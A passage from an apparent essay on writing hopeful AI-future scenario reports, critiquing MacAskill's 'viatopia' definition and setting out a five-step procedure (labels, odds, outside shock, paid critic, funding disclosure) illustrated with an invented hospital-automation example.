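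MacAskill defines "viatopia" more exactly in a footnote to the version he posted on a forum, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026). He defines a "best feasible outcome" as a history so good that, judged from today, there is only a one-in-10,000 chance of a better one. A society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of being certain of such an outcome.

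The next table applies this to three invented societies. The best feasible outcome is worth 100, human extinction is worth 0, and a society needs at least 50 to qualify.

| Society | Possible outcomes | Expected value | Viatopia? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable but unable to change | 40 for certain | 40 | No |
| Open and careful | 60% chance of 90, 40% chance of 20 | 62 | Yes |
| Reckless | 55% chance of 100, 45% chance of extinction | 55 | Yes |

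The last row shows a weakness of the definition. A society with a 45 percent risk of extinction can qualify as a viatopia, although MacAskill lists a very low risk of catastrophe as something a viatopia should have. For people who reject this kind of calculation, he offers a second version, which requires a very high probability of a nearly ideal outcome and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one. That version excludes the reckless society, and also the open and careful one until its chances improve. Report makers would do better to use the second version, because few readers would call a future with a 45 percent risk of extinction hopeful.

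David Mathers, a commenter on the forum, raised a more basic objection when he asked why people who are bad at describing utopia would be any better at describing viatopia. MacAskill's examples suggest a reply. Lost hikers may not know where they should end up but can still tell that higher ground will help them see. Similarly, people with opposite ideas about the good life can agree that nuclear war would ruin both.

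The reply works best for the simplest items on the list. We know that education helps teenagers because millions of them have grown up, but nobody has seen a civilisation go through the arrival of superintelligence. The items about reflection and argument are harder still. Another commenter, Wei Dai, pointed out that people strongly disagree about which arguments are better, so they would also disagree about whether the better ones were winning. A report can therefore use viatopia with some confidence as a reason to avoid war and permanent dictatorship, but with much less confidence as a plan for how humanity should reach decisions.

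A third commenter, Tristan Katz, thought that any positive vision of superintelligence should say explicitly that people ought to delay it until it is safe. Jonas Hallgren replied that delay may not be possible, and that people find it easier to work towards something specific than to obey a warning. Oettingen's experiments partly support both views, because neither a pleasant goal nor the bad news produced strong commitment on its own.

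Viatopia is most practical for scenario writers as a test of how reversible each step is. A later parliament can fairly easily raise or abolish a citizen's dividend, but handing nuclear weapons to AI may be impossible to undo. A report should offer more evidence for taking steps that are harder to reverse.

### A procedure for makers and judges

The following five steps help makers keep a report hopeful without misleading its readers. A judge can also check which steps the makers of a finished report skipped.

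1. Mark each event as desired, tolerated or merely expected. Richard Ngo's main complaint in *Selective Optimism* was that readers of *AI 2040* can't tell these apart.
2. State the odds of each necessary step, assuming that the earlier ones have happened. Then state the odds of reaching the outcome by any route.
3. Add a shock. Somebody who didn't write the story should choose it, and it should come from the new society itself, unlike the earthquake in the Forum's workshop.
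4. Pay a critic, and promise in advance to publish the objections that remain.
5. Disclose who funded the report and what they would gain if readers believed it.

Here is an invented passage about a country of ten million people:

> In 2031, hospitals begin to use AI for appointments, bills and patient records. By 2034, 40,000 clerks have lost their jobs. A tax on the companies that supply the AI pays the clerks a full wage while they retrain as carers. By 2040, every person over 80 who lives alone has a visitor every day.

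The writers label the hospitals' use of AI as expected, the job losses as tolerated, and the tax and daily visits as desired. Before they added these labels, a reader could have thought they welcomed the job losses as a source of carers.

Next, they ask a panel for odds. Suppose it gives the hospitals' use of AI a 90 percent chance, the job losses 60 percent, the tax 30 percent, and the daily visits 50 percent, each assuming the earlier steps have happened. The chance of the whole story is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5, or about 8 percent. But the visits don't depend on clerks losing their jobs, since the country could recruit other people and pay them from ordinary taxes. The writers therefore also ask for the chance of daily visits by any route, which the panel puts at 15 percent, and print both figures.

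For the shock, an outsider imagines that in 2036 the largest AI supplier threatens to switch off its system unless the government repeals the tax. The hospitals no longer have the clerks to book appointments without it. The writers decide that hospitals must keep a second system ready, such as an open-weight model on their own computers, and add its cost to the budget.

The critic checks the numbers. About 240,000 people over 80 live alone in this country. If all 40,000 clerks became carers, worked five days a week and visited six people a day, they would manage only about 171,000 visits a day, too few to see everyone daily. Many clerks also won't want to be carers. Visiting everyone every other day would take 120,000 visits a day, or 28,000 carers, which the country could reach with 20,000 former clerks and 8,000 other recruits.

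The writers disclose that a home-care company paid for their work. The company would earn money from the visits, so a judge might ask why the writers rely on paid carers in the story and never consider giving families more free time to visit their parents.

The revised passage reads:

> Hospitals will probably use AI for most of their office work by the early 2030s. Up to 40,000 clerks may lose their jobs, an unwanted effect of this plan. The government should tax the AI suppliers, pay the clerks a full wage while they retrain for work they choose, and require every hospital to keep a backup AI system ready. If 28,000 people become carers, everyone over 80 who lives alone could have a visitor every other day by 2040. Our panel gives this a 25 percent chance. A home-care company funded the study.

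It promises half as many visits as the first version, and a health minister could work out from it which laws to draft.
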